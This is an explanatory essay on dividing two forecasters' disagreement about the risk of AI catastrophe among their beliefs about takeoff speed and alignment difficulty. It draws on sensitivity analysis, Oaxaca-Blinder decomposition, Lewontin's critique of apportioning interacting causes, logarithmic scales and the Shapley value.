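In a separate model, Froolow added time to Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith's premises cover what has to happen before a catastrophe, but not whether something else might happen first. Froolow treats the future as a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, and other disasters such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. If alignment is solved or another disaster happens first, an AI catastrophe can no longer happen.

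The dates come from Froolow's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that used only these medians, the solution would always arrive a few years too late. Froolow instead simulated the timeline thousands of times with dates drawn at random from the survey answers, so the solution sometimes came first. This lowered the estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%, even though the chance of each step stayed fixed.

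Some of those 3.1 percentage points went to other disasters, so they don't all represent extra safety. Froolow also assumes that alignment is solved all at once and that the solution removes the risk completely, and admits that the first assumption is probably unrealistic. Still, the model shows that two people could agree on the probability of all six steps and differ by almost a third on the total just because one of them allows for a race, which comparing their probabilities for the steps wouldn't reveal.

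Takeoff speed enters Froolow's model indirectly, through the time between the invention of advanced AI and a catastrophe. If this time is short, a solution is unlikely to arrive in between, and the race makes less difference to the risk. Moving the date of invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk. The model can't separate a fast takeoff from other reasons why a catastrophe might come soon after the invention of AI, such as careless deployment.

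### Extracting arguments from text

Pilditch and Froolow each had to decide what the argument was before they could model it. Meyer's software, also called AMTAIR, uses language models to do this automatically. The thesis chapter *AMTAIR* describes two main stages. In the first, a language model reads a text and outlines which claims influence which others. A person can check this outline before the second stage, in which the software generates a question for every probability the network needs. A language model answers these questions using the author's own figures or, where there are none, by guessing from the wording. The software then builds the network and displays it as an interactive diagram.

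Meyer tried the software on a textbook network with three variables, in which rain and a sprinkler can both make the grass wet, and on Carlsmith's report. The software extracted 23 variables, 29 arrows and more than 100 questions about probabilities from the report. Meyer doesn't report any measured accuracy, and mentions 70–80% only as the level of structural accuracy that might make the software useful.

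Both published examples contain inconsistent numbers. In the textbook example, the table lists a 32% chance that the grass is wet and a 45% chance that the sprinkler is on, but its conditional probabilities imply about 45% for the grass and 32% for the sprinkler. The excerpt from the Carlsmith network gives a 20.8% probability that humanity is disempowered and a 95% probability of catastrophe given disempowerment. Together these imply a probability of catastrophe of about 20%, but the excerpt lists 5%. The 20.8% is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises, and the correct figure for disempowerment is 5.4%.

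Meyer also had two people independently map a different paper on AI risk by hand. Each took four to six hours, while the software took less than two minutes. The two people's diagrams were nearly identical, but their figures for the same probability differed by as much as 30 percentage points, which is more than the gap between Ruth and Omar. If two people can read such different numbers into one text, a difference between networks extracted from two texts may not mean that their writers disagree.

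The software can also miss dependence between claims. In *Discussion*, another chapter of the thesis, Meyer gives the example of someone writing that current methods might achieve alignment but that economic incentives make technical solutions look insufficient. The software might extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives without connecting them. If a modeller suspects a missing connection, Meyer suggests adding a variable for a hidden common cause, or calculating how much the result could change under different assumptions about dependence, much like the 9% to 41% range above. Meyer expects that comparing extracted networks will show which disagreements lead people to different conclusions, but hasn't tested this.

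In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) compare people's arguments on a large scale, but without probabilities. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the reasoning behind them from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimists with pessimists, including people who had never debated each other, and looked for conflicting claims. Of 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, 7,526 (82%) had conclusions that one person couldn't consistently hold, compared with 37% of pairs about AI and employment.

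Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement a root if it doesn't depend on the others, and derivative if it would disappear once its root was resolved. Suppose Ruth and Omar disagree about whether developers could recover from a serious mistake only because Ruth expects a fast takeoff and Omar doesn't. Their disagreement about takeoff speed is then the root, and their disagreement about recovery is derivative. If Ruth would think recovery was impossible even in a slow takeoff, both disagreements are roots.

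One comparison is between the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control over superintelligence. They agree that human extinction would be unacceptable and share a view of what current AI can do. They disagree about forecasts and causes, including how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. This makes their disagreement a good candidate for a Bayesian network, which can represent forecasts and causal claims. Representing a dispute about values would require extending the network to an influence diagram.

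The labels still don't show how much of a gap each root accounts for. If LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed at the root about both the speed of progress and the chance of recovery, either disagreement might explain nearly all of the difference in their risk estimates. The labels also depend on premises that speakers left implicit. The language models had to supply at least one such premise for 76% of the conclusions, and about a third of all the causal claims were supplied this way. Koçak and colleagues did have two human coders check the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers.

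### Structure, dependence and validation

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list what researchers would need to work out before people could rely on models of AI risk. It concentrates on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on some forms of loss of control. These problems have more practical importance now that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, because there is no agreement about what that is.

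Jackson and colleagues observe that people who study catastrophic AI risk disagree about both the scenarios and the numbers that belong in them. Most respond by describing several scenarios in prose, which makes it hard to compare how likely they are. Engineers who assess nuclear plants can usually specify in advance how the parts might fail, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended environments, so a modeller can't be confident of having listed all the ways it might fail. Jackson and colleagues consider it unsettled which model architecture to use and whether to use several models at once.

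They favour Bayesian networks over simpler models that treat the variables as independent or only weakly related. The later stages of a cyberattack, for example, can succeed only if the earlier ones do. But networks become hard to compute as they grow, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated estimates of all the conditional probabilities. Adding the dependence that the 2023 Analytica model lacks would therefore mean asking experts for more of these estimates.

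Jackson and colleagues also list validation as an open problem, including how to measure a model's quality and keep track of its assumptions. Evidence from capability tests and real incidents can help update some probabilities in a network, but it can't directly test the final steps of an argument like Carlsmith's, since nobody has observed an AI permanently disempowering humanity.

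## Changing one belief at a time

The simplest way to find out how much a belief matters is *substitution*, which means changing that belief and leaving everything else alone. For example, someone with a model of AI risk can replace their own estimate of takeoff speed with another person's, recompute the probability of catastrophe, and see how much it changes.

People often argue this way without a model. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that we should expect superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Some readers objected that the essay relies on a very fast takeoff. A defender asked whether three years with near-human AI, before it became superintelligent, would change the conclusion. One critic replied that those three years would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely.

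Substitution needs only one number from the other person, so a pessimist can try out an optimist's view of takeoff without accepting the optimist's diagram or knowing the rest of the optimist's beliefs. Anyone who has the model can check the result. Substitution also shows which estimates would barely change anyone's answer, so people can focus on discussing the others.

If the variables don't interact, substitution also divides a gap completely. Suppose the hotel with fixed prices charges £100 a night and £10 for breakfast. One guest stays five nights and eats five breakfasts, and another stays two nights and eats one. Their bills differ by £340, of which £300 is due to nights and £40 to breakfasts, whichever we substitute first.

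### Sensitivity analysis and tornado charts

Modellers in many fields use the same method, which they call one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. They vary one input to a model, keep the others fixed at a baseline, and record how much the output changes. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* calls this the most popular kind of sensitivity analysis in the literature, although statisticians have long known its shortcomings.

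Modellers often show the results in a tornado chart. As TreeAge's *Running Tornado diagrams for CE models* explains, each input has a horizontal bar showing how much the output varies over that input's range of uncertainty. The bars are ordered from widest at the top to narrowest at the bottom. Analytica, the program the MTAIR team used, has a function that makes these charts easy to produce, according to Analytica's *Tornado charts*.

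To chart a disagreement between two people, an analyst could make each bar of a tornado chart run from one person's value to the other's. A belief they share would then have no bar, however uncertain they both are about it. O'Reilly's *Figuring Out What Is Important* recommends tornado charts to managers whose colleagues disagree about a model's inputs. If the disputed input is near the bottom of the chart, the disagreement isn't worth more of their time, but if it is near the top, they have to work through it.

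### A pessimist and an optimist

Suppose a catastrophe happens if and only if takeoff is fast and alignment is hard. Two forecasters accept this rule and treat takeoff and alignment as independent. The pessimist gives 80% to fast takeoff and 90% to hard alignment, and the optimist gives 20% and 30%. Pairing either forecaster's probability for takeoff with either's probability for alignment gives four possible values for the risk of catastrophe.

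| Belief about takeoff | Belief about alignment | Calculation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's | Optimist's | 20% × 30% | 6% |
| Pessimist's | Optimist's | 80% × 30% | 24% |
| Optimist's | Pessimist's | 20% × 90% | 18% |
| Pessimist's | Pessimist's | 80% × 90% | 72% |

The gap between the forecasters is 66 percentage points. If the optimist adopts the pessimist's view of takeoff, the optimist's risk estimate rises from 6% to 24%, an increase of 18 points, or 27% of the gap. But if the optimist has already adopted the pessimist's view of alignment, the same change in takeoff raises the estimate from 18% to 72%, an increase of 54 points, or 82% of the gap.

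The order matters because a fast takeoff is dangerous only when alignment is hard. The optimist thinks this is 30% likely and the pessimist thinks it is 90% likely, so extra probability of a fast takeoff adds three times as much risk under the pessimist's view of alignment. (Measured as a ratio, the change multiplies the risk by four in either order, so the disagreement between the two answers also depends on the choice of scale.)

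The separate effects don't add up to the gap either. Starting from the optimist's beliefs, changing only takeoff adds 18 points and changing only alignment adds 12, for a total of 30 points, or 45% of the gap. Starting from the pessimist's beliefs, adopting the optimist's view of takeoff removes 54 points and adopting the optimist's view of alignment removes 48, for a total of 102 points, or 155% of the gap. An optimist who changed each belief separately might wrongly conclude that a third disagreement explains the rest of the gap.

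Freezing the other variables stops them from moving, but the result still depends on the values at which the modeller froze them. Oracle's *Measuring Variable Effects with the Tornado Analysis Tool* nevertheless describes freezing as a way to remove their effects from the measurement.

A tornado chart also doesn't show how far a belief would have to move to make a given difference. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends spiderplots for this. They show fewer variables in more detail, including how much each one has to change to reach a break-even point. In this example, even an optimist who became certain of a fast takeoff, but changed no other belief, would put the risk at only 30%, less than halfway to the pessimist's 72%.

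Order matters less when the interaction is weaker. In Ruth and Omar's network, catastrophe can also follow a slow takeoff, or a fast one when alignment is easy. Takeoff accounts for 8.8 points (40%) of their 22-point disagreement if it changes first and 13.75 points (62.5%) if it changes last.

The effect of a substitution also depends on the table for catastrophe, which real forecasters may not share. In the discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter denied that a gradual takeoff would remove the main difficulty. Even if a dragon takes a decade rather than a day to grow large enough to burn down a city, its owners still can't safely test their plan for controlling it once it is full-grown. Suppose someone with this view expects no catastrophe if alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard, gives catastrophe a probability of 95% with a fast takeoff and 90% with a slow one. If this person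 shares the pessimist's 90% probability that alignment is hard, lowering the probability of a fast takeoff from 80% to 20% reduces their risk estimate by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 54 for the pessimist.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

Demographers and economists have a standard way to handle separate effects that don't add up to the total. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace it to a method for comparing rates that the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. One population might have a higher death rate than another because more of its members are old, or because people of the same age are more likely to die. Kitagawa's method divides the difference between these explanations, and one version has a separate part for their interaction. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published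 similar methods for studying pay gaps, without knowing of Kitagawa's work.

Kitagawa's calculation has the same form as the calculation of the probability of catastrophe in Ruth's network, with age groups in place of the combinations of takeoff and alignment. A population's death rate is the sum, over all age groups, of the proportion of people in each group times the death rate in that group.

The extra part is easy to see in the pay gap. Suppose the men at a company have 10 years of experience on average and earn an extra £2 an hour for each year, while the women have 6 years and earn an extra £1.50 for each. Experience then adds £20 an hour to the men's pay and £9 to the women's, a gap of £11. Giving the women the men's experience alone would raise their pay by £6, and giving them the men's rate alone would raise it by £3. The remaining £2 is the 50p difference in rate multiplied by the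 four-year difference in experience, and the women would gain it only if both changed.

The forecasters' gap splits in the same way. Let *p* be the optimist's probability of a fast takeoff and *q* the optimist's probability of hard alignment. Let Δp and Δq be the amounts by which the pessimist's probabilities are higher. The gap is then

(p + Δp)(q + Δq) − pq = qΔp + pΔq + ΔpΔq.

The term qΔp is the effect of changing takeoff alone, and pΔq is the effect of changing alignment alone. The term ΔpΔq appears because multiplying out the brackets also multiplies the two differences by each other. Since p is 0.2, q is 0.3 and both differences are 0.6,

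0.66 = 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.36.

So takeoff alone accounts for 27% of the gap, alignment alone for 18%, and the interaction for 55%.

The same point can be shown with rectangles. The optimist's risk is the area of a rectangle with sides p and q, and the pessimist's rectangle is both longer and wider. The extra area consists of a strip along one side, a strip along the other, and a corner piece between them that exists only because the rectangle grew in both directions.

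*The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) gives the formula from both sides. From the pessimist's side, the split is 0.54 + 0.48 − 0.36. Each separate effect includes the whole corner piece, so the formula subtracts it once to avoid counting it twice. From the optimist's side, neither effect includes the corner piece, so the two effects add up to less than the gap.

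### Who gets the interaction?

An analyst who wants to divide the whole 66-point gap between takeoff and alignment has to assign the 36 points as well. If they all go to takeoff, it gets 54 points and alignment gets 12. If they all go to alignment, takeoff gets 18 and alignment gets 48.

The forecasters' beliefs give no reason to prefer either division. The interaction would vanish if the forecasters agreed about takeoff, because Δp would be zero, but it would also vanish if they agreed about alignment. More evidence about AI wouldn't settle the question either, because the analyst already knows all four risks in the table. Any rule for assigning the 36 points is therefore a convention, unless it relies on a reason from outside the model.

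Leaving out the interaction is also a choice, and it can change the results, as Iams and Thornton (1975) showed in *Decomposition of Differences* using data from the 1960 census.

Economists studying pay sometimes do have a further reason. If employers pay men fairly and underpay women, the men's rate is the right one for valuing the difference in experience. In the example above, experience then accounts for £8 of the gap, including the £2 interaction, and unequal rates account for £3. If employers instead pay women fairly and overpay men, experience accounts for £6 and unequal rates for £5. Jann notes that Oaxaca called this choice of rate an "index number problem". Statisticians measuring inflation face a similar choice, because their answer depends on whether they price last year's shopping or this year's.

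The counterpart for the forecasters would be a reason to think that one of them is right about alignment. Their difference over takeoff accounts for 18 points if the optimist is right and 54 if the pessimist is. But they also disagree about alignment, so neither is likely to accept the other's figure as the standard.

When economists have no reason to treat either group's rate as the fair one, some use the average of the two, which splits the interaction equally. Others weight each group's rate by its size. If there were nine optimists for every pessimist, this rule would attribute 21.6 points, or 33% of the gap, to takeoff. The share of two people's disagreement attributed to takeoff would then depend on how many others agreed with each of them, which seems hard to justify.

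This does not make the original substitutions wrong. Jann interprets each separate effect as the answer to a "what if" question, such as how much the women's average pay would change if they had the men's experience and kept their own rates. Similarly, the optimist's risk would rise by 18 points if the optimist adopted only the pessimist's view of takeoff, and the pessimist's risk would fall by 54 points if the pessimist adopted only the optimist's view. Each number is the effect of one forecaster changing their mind, so it is a mistake to report either as the part of the disagreement that is due to takeoff.

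### More than two beliefs

When only two beliefs differ, both starting points still give the same ranking of their effects. The effect of changing the takeoff belief is 6 points larger than that of changing the alignment belief from either side, because starting from the pessimist's beliefs instead of the optimist's adds the same 36 points to both effects.

With a third belief, the ranking can depend on whose model the chart starts from. Suppose the forecasters also disagree about whether terrorists will misuse AI, and this adds 20 points to the pessimist's risk regardless of takeoff and alignment. Misuse then ranks first on a tornado chart drawn from the optimist's side, where takeoff adds 18 points and alignment 12, but last on one drawn from the pessimist's side, where they account for 54 and 48. Colleagues who followed O'Reilly's advice would spend their time on different questions depending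 on which chart they used.

One-at-a-time analysis also tests a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of beliefs grows. If two people differ on ten beliefs, there are 1,024 ways to combine their views. Changing one belief at a time from one person's views tests 11 of these, including the starting point. Doing the same from the other person's views as well brings the total to 22.

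Andrea Saltelli makes a similar point about inputs that can take any value in a range. With two inputs, the possible combinations form a square with the baseline at the centre. Changing one input at a time traces a cross that stays inside the largest circle that fits in the square, so it misses the corners, where both inputs are extreme. That circle covers 79% of the square. With three inputs, the equivalent sphere covers 52% of the cube, and with ten inputs the equivalent shape covers only 0.25% of the space. The rest goes unexplored, including the combinations in which many inputs are extreme. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues found in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that 42% of the highly cited papers they reviewed failed to explore the possible inputs properly.

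Saltelli's remedy is to spread the trial values as evenly as possible over all the combinations. For two people who differ on ten yes-or-no questions, a computer could easily calculate the risk for all 1,024 combinations of their answers. But takeoff would then have 512 separate effects, one for each combination of answers to the other nine questions, and the analyst would still need a rule for turning them into a single share of the disagreement.

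## The view that no share exists when causes interact

Some scientists and philosophers think that no rule for dividing the forecasters' 36-point interaction could be right, because when causes interact, the question of how much of the result is due to each has no answer. Most of their examples come from genetics and medicine.

### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) during a dispute about how much of people's IQ is due to their genes. He observed that if two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man prepares the mortar while his partner does the bricklaying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be an absurd way to divide the credit. He thought it just as absurd to say how much of a single person's height comes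 from their genes and how much from their environment.

Statisticians use analysis of variance to divide the variation in height across a population, which avoids having to divide up one man's height. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, and that the answer changes with the population. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of a strain of chicken that grows yellow legs if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one of them and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, feeds some birds white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from diet.

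The same thing can happen with forecasters. In a group who all think alignment is hard, differences over takeoff might explain all of the disagreement about catastrophe. Differences over alignment might explain all of it in another group who all expect a fast takeoff, even if both groups agree exactly on how takeoff and alignment combine to cause a catastrophe.

Lewontin also pointed out that removing one source of variation can increase the total variation. Suppose one new forecaster shares the pessimist's view of takeoff and the optimist's view of alignment, which gives a risk of 24%, and another has the opposite combination, which gives 18%. Their estimates are 6 points apart. If the second forecaster adopted the first's view of takeoff, the second's estimate would rise to 72%, and the gap would grow to 48 points.

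Lewontin wanted biologists to look for the "norm of reaction", a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment, instead of shares. Biologists rarely have such a table, but the pessimist and the optimist have the equivalent because they know the risk for all four combinations of their beliefs. Someone who agreed with Lewontin would show them those four numbers and not summarise them as a share.

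Lewontin allowed one exception, for effects that simply add, as nights and breakfasts do on the hotel bill. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), distinguished how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. When gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, Newtonian physics calculates each force separately and adds them, so we can tell what each contributed from that particle alone. Analysis of variance measures only differences between cases.

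Additive effects let us divide a difference between two cases among its causes, but not always the outcome of a single case. If fertiliser adds 10 cm to any plant, a gardener can explain why one plant is taller than another, but can't divide a single plant's height between seed and soil, since without either there would be no plant. A gap between two forecasters is a difference, so we could divide it if the effects of its causes added, but they don't.

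### Fractions that sum to more than 100%

Epidemiologists often estimate the fraction of disease cases attributable to a cause, meaning the fraction that would not have occurred without it. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. The yearly rate per 100,000 people is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would have been 4, so 67% are attributable to drinking. These fractions add up to 142% because both include the cases that needed both causes.

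These rates happen to be in the same proportions as the forecasters' four risks (6%, 18%, 24% and 72%). By the same calculation, 75% of the pessimist's risk is attributable to having the pessimist's view of takeoff rather than the optimist's, and 67% to having the pessimist's view of alignment.

Rothman and Greenland add that such a total has no upper limit. *The causal pie model*, which applies Rothman's ideas to biology, gives the example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. Each is 100% responsible for the light, so the total is 500%. Carlsmith's argument needs all six of his premises, so if the catastrophe he describes happened, the total would be 600%.

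Subtracting the other causes' shares from 100% therefore doesn't give the share of the remaining cause. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute from the 1970s, when scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to people's jobs. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for so much that far less than 40% was left. The estimate may well have been too high, but the critics couldn't show that by subtraction. Similarly, if adopting the optimist's view of alignment would remove 73% of the forecasters' gap, takeoff could still account for more than 27%.

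If a fast takeoff is dangerous only when alignment is hard, their joint effect belongs to neither takeoff nor alignment. A moderate version of this view would credit takeoff with 18 points and alignment with 12, and label the other 36 as joint. But even the 18 points depend on the optimist's 30% probability that alignment is hard. If the optimist were certain that alignment is easy, adopting the pessimist's view of takeoff would not raise the optimist's risk estimate. A strict follower of Lewontin would therefore refuse to credit takeoff with even the 18 points.

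Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends comparing causes, as we do when we ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. The factories are an easy case if their pollution adds up, like the bricks. Even when causes interact, though, one can matter more than another without either having a definite share. The forecasters' difference over takeoff ranks above their difference over alignment from either side, but that ranking doesn't determine how to split the 66 points.

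### Changing the scale

One reply to Lewontin is that the effects do add if we measure them on the right scale. The pessimist's risk is 12 times the optimist's. Takeoff multiplies the risk by 4 and alignment multiplies it by 3, in either order. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

ln 12 = ln 4 + ln 3, or 2.485 = 1.386 + 1.099.

On this scale takeoff accounts for 56% of the disagreement and alignment for 44%, with no interaction left over.

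Logarithms suit this case because the forecasters agree that a catastrophe needs both a fast takeoff and hard alignment, so each multiplies two probabilities to get the risk. The logarithm is the only smooth scale, apart from the choice of units and zero point, on which the effects add for every pair of forecasters who calculate the risk this way. If the scale only has to work for one pair, many other scales work too. For example, we could score the four risks of 6%, 18%, 24% and 72% as 0, 1, 9 and 10. Takeoff would then add 9 whether it is changed before or after alignment, and its share would be 90%.

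However, the forecasters could just as well compare their probabilities of survival, which are 94% for the optimist and 28% for the pessimist. If they compare the logarithms of these probabilities, the order matters even more than it does in percentage points. They could also compare the logarithms of the odds, which the 2023 Analytica model used when fitting curves to reviewers' answers.

| Scale | Takeoff's share if the optimist changes it first | Takeoff's share if the optimist changes it last |
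|---|---|---|
| Risk, in percentage points | 27% | 82% |
| Logarithm of risk | 56% | 56% |
| Logarithm of the odds | 43% | 67% |
| Logarithm of survival | 18% | 89% |

Medical researchers have the same problem when they describe a treatment's effect. Huitfeldt (2022) recounts in *Mindel C. Sheps* that Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, asked in 1958 whether to count the living or the dead. If a drug triples the risk of death in one group, applying the same ratio to a patient who starts with a 40% risk would give an impossible 120%. Multiplying the patient's chance of survival by a fraction instead always gives a valid probability.

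*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) connects the choice of scale to how the treatment works. Suppose a drug kills a tenth of the patients who would otherwise have lived, regardless of their other conditions. It then multiplies the chance of survival by 0.9 in every group, while the ratio of death risks with and without the drug varies between groups. Under assumptions like these, the ratio of survival chances is the better measure for harmful treatments, and the ratio of death risks is better for protective ones.

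By this reasoning, the logarithm of risk suits the pessimist and the optimist because they think a catastrophe needs both a fast takeoff and hard alignment. If they thought either was enough, survival would need both a slow takeoff and easy alignment, so the probability of survival would be the product. Effects would then add on the logarithm of survival, and takeoff's share would be 42% in either order. Choosing a scale can therefore settle the share only for people who already agree on how the causes combine.

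Even then, the share may answer a different question from the one being asked. The 56% is takeoff's share of a twelvefold ratio, and it would be the same if the two risks were 0.06% and 0.72%. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe would usually care about the difference in percentage points, which is a hundred times larger in the original example than with these smaller risks.

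### Asking what would happen if they agreed

Another reply is to replace questions about shares with contrastive questions, which compare two specified situations. The philosopher Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism of analysis of variance but thinks we can still measure a cause's strength by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a stated alternative. For instance, we can ask whether the pessimist and the optimist would still disagree about catastrophe if they agreed about takeoff.

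If the optimist and the pessimist agreed on the probability of a fast takeoff, they would still disagree about the risk, unless that probability was zero. The size of their disagreement would depend on the probability they agreed on. At the optimist's 20%, their risk estimates would be 6% and 18%, a gap of 12 points. The gap would be 30 points at 50% and 48 points at the pessimist's 80%. Each gap can be calculated exactly without assigning the interaction to either cause.

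Contrastive questions are enough for many purposes. If the optimist is about to read a report arguing for a fast takeoff, the two of them may want to know how far apart they would be if the report persuaded the optimist. But a funder who wants to know whether the dispute is mainly about takeoff gets a list of comparisons that don't add up to the total disagreement. The answers also don't show whether the two are more likely to reach agreement on takeoff or on alignment, or whether someone who changed their mind about takeoff would also change it about alignment.

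### Two sides with different networks

So far the forecasters have agreed on how takeoff and alignment combine. In real debates, some people think a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong, as in Carlsmith's chain of premises, while others think survival requires many things to go right. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2022) puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He believes most possible outcomes are ruin and only a narrow range of paths avoids it.

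Each side can make the other look overconfident. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends Yudkowsky and Soares's book against the philosopher William MacAskill. It argues that optimists need a series of claims to all be true, and that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them together. Someone who was 98% sure of each of five independent claims would be only about 90% sure of all five. MacAskill answered that the book argues for far more than a 10% chance of ruin, and that he doesn't hold several of the claims in question.

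Beliefs about takeoff speed influence which picture someone finds natural. If takeoff is slow, people can respond to problems in many ways that nobody has planned yet, so it seems odd to list necessary conditions for survival. If takeoff is fast, there may be time only for what developers have prepared in advance. Expecting a fast takeoff can itself rest on an "any one of these is enough" argument. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists several advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, and argues that each alone could let AI quickly outperform humans in science and engineering.

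People also dispute whether takeoff is a premise of the argument. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Clara Collier withdrew her most extreme description of the takeoff that Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on, but she maintained that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AGI is radically different from earlier systems. If she is right, someone who rejects such a jump can reject the scenario outright; otherwise, the jump only changes how likely the scenario is.

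Suppose the pessimist now thinks that either condition is enough for a catastrophe, because a fast takeoff leaves no time to apply even an easy solution, and no amount of time is enough if alignment is hard. The optimist still thinks both are necessary. The table shows the risk under each rule, and the last column shows the risk for someone who thinks the two rules are equally likely.

| Belief about takeoff | Belief about alignment | Both needed | Either enough | Rules equally likely |
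|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's | Optimist's | 6% | 44% | 25% |
| Pessimist's | Optimist's | 24% | 86% | 55% |
| Optimist's | Pessimist's | 18% | 92% | 55% |
| Pessimist's | Pessimist's | 72% | 98% | 85% |

The gap is now 92 points, from 6% to 98%. If the optimist adopts only the pessimist's rule, their risk estimate rises by 38 points, more than twice the 18-point rise from adopting only the pessimist's view of takeoff. If the pessimist adopts only the optimist's rule, their estimate falls by 26 points, compared with 6 points from adopting only the optimist's view of takeoff. An analyst who gave both forecasters the same rule would miss what may be their most important disagreement.

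A larger network can include both rules, with one more box to represent which rule is correct. Each forecaster can then give each rule a probability. Barrett and Baum proposed much the same thing for the gate they labelled "AND/OR?".

The larger network can remove the interaction. In the last column, adopting the pessimist's view of takeoff adds 30 points whichever view of alignment goes with it. Two forecasters who both thought the rules equally likely would therefore differ by 60 points, with exactly half of that gap due to takeoff. Takeoff and alignment still interact under each rule, but the interactions cancel on average because hard alignment makes a fast takeoff matter more under one rule and makes takeoff irrelevant under the other.

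Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, describe a similar case with two imaginary patients. Either of two exposures makes the first patient ill, while the second becomes ill only after both. Either exposure alone therefore makes half of the patients ill and both together make all of them ill, so the effects appear to add. The same figures would result if each exposure made a different patient ill and there were no interaction. Effects that add on average are enough to divide a gap, but they don't show that the causes work separately.

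The division also depends on how the new box connects to the others. Suppose both forecasters think "either is enough" is 90% likely to be the right rule if takeoff is fast and 10% likely if it is slow. Their risk estimates are then 81% and 21%. The gap is still 60 points, but takeoff now accounts for 54 of them (90%) because it also affects which rule applies. If the forecasters also disagree about the new box, that third belief interacts with the other two, and the original problem returns.

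A realistic network would need many more boxes. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one kind of disaster can make another more likely. For example, restricting access to the most capable models might prevent misuse but might also concentrate power. Two people could agree about both effects and still disagree about whether restrictions are safer overall, if they consider different disasters more likely. A network can represent this disagreement if it models the disasters separately.

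Adding nodes works only if both sides are willing to assign probabilities to them. A few of Carlsmith's reviewers rejected his way of dividing up the question, and a larger network that contained his six premises would still require them to give the same probabilities.

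## Averaging over every order with the Shapley value

The pessimist and the optimist differ by 66 points. Takeoff accounts for 18 of these if the optimist changes that belief first and 54 if the optimist changes it last. Since there is no reason to prefer either order, an analyst can average the two, which gives takeoff 36 points, or 55% of the gap. Alignment accounts for 12 points if it changes first and 48 if it changes last, for an average of 30 points, or 45%. Ruth and Omar differ by 22 points, of which takeoff accounts for an average of 11.3, or 51%.

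This average is the *Shapley value*. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what people gain by working together. Suppose a singer earns £100 a night alone, a guitarist earns £60 alone, and they earn £400 as a duo. The singer adds £100 by arriving first and £340 by arriving second, so the singer's Shapley value is the average, £220. The same calculation gives the guitarist £180.

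### The formula and the four axioms

Three beliefs can change in 6 different orders, and ten beliefs in more than 3.6 million. The formula for the share of belief *i* groups together the orders that give the same result:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of beliefs on which the forecasters differ. S is a set of beliefs, not including *i*, that the optimist has already changed to match the pessimist's, and |S| is the number of beliefs in S. The sum runs over every possible S, including the empty set. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the beliefs in S change before *i*. An exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. v(S) is the rise in the optimist's risk estimate from changing the beliefs in S, so the second bracket is the further rise from changing *i* next.

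For example, take the case in which the forecasters also disagree about misuse by terrorists, worth 20 points in any order. Takeoff comes first in a third of the orders, after misuse alone in a sixth, after alignment alone in a sixth, and after both in a third. Its share is therefore

⅓ × 18 + ⅙ × 18 + ⅙ × 54 + ⅓ × 54 = 36.

Takeoff still gets 36 points, though the gap is now 86 points and its percentage has fallen to 42%.

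Defenders of the Shapley value argue for it from four axioms, which Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, call "very compelling". They use the rule to divide a variance, but the axioms apply equally to a gap:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole gap.
- *Symmetry*: if two beliefs always have the same effect when added to the same set of other changes, they get equal shares.
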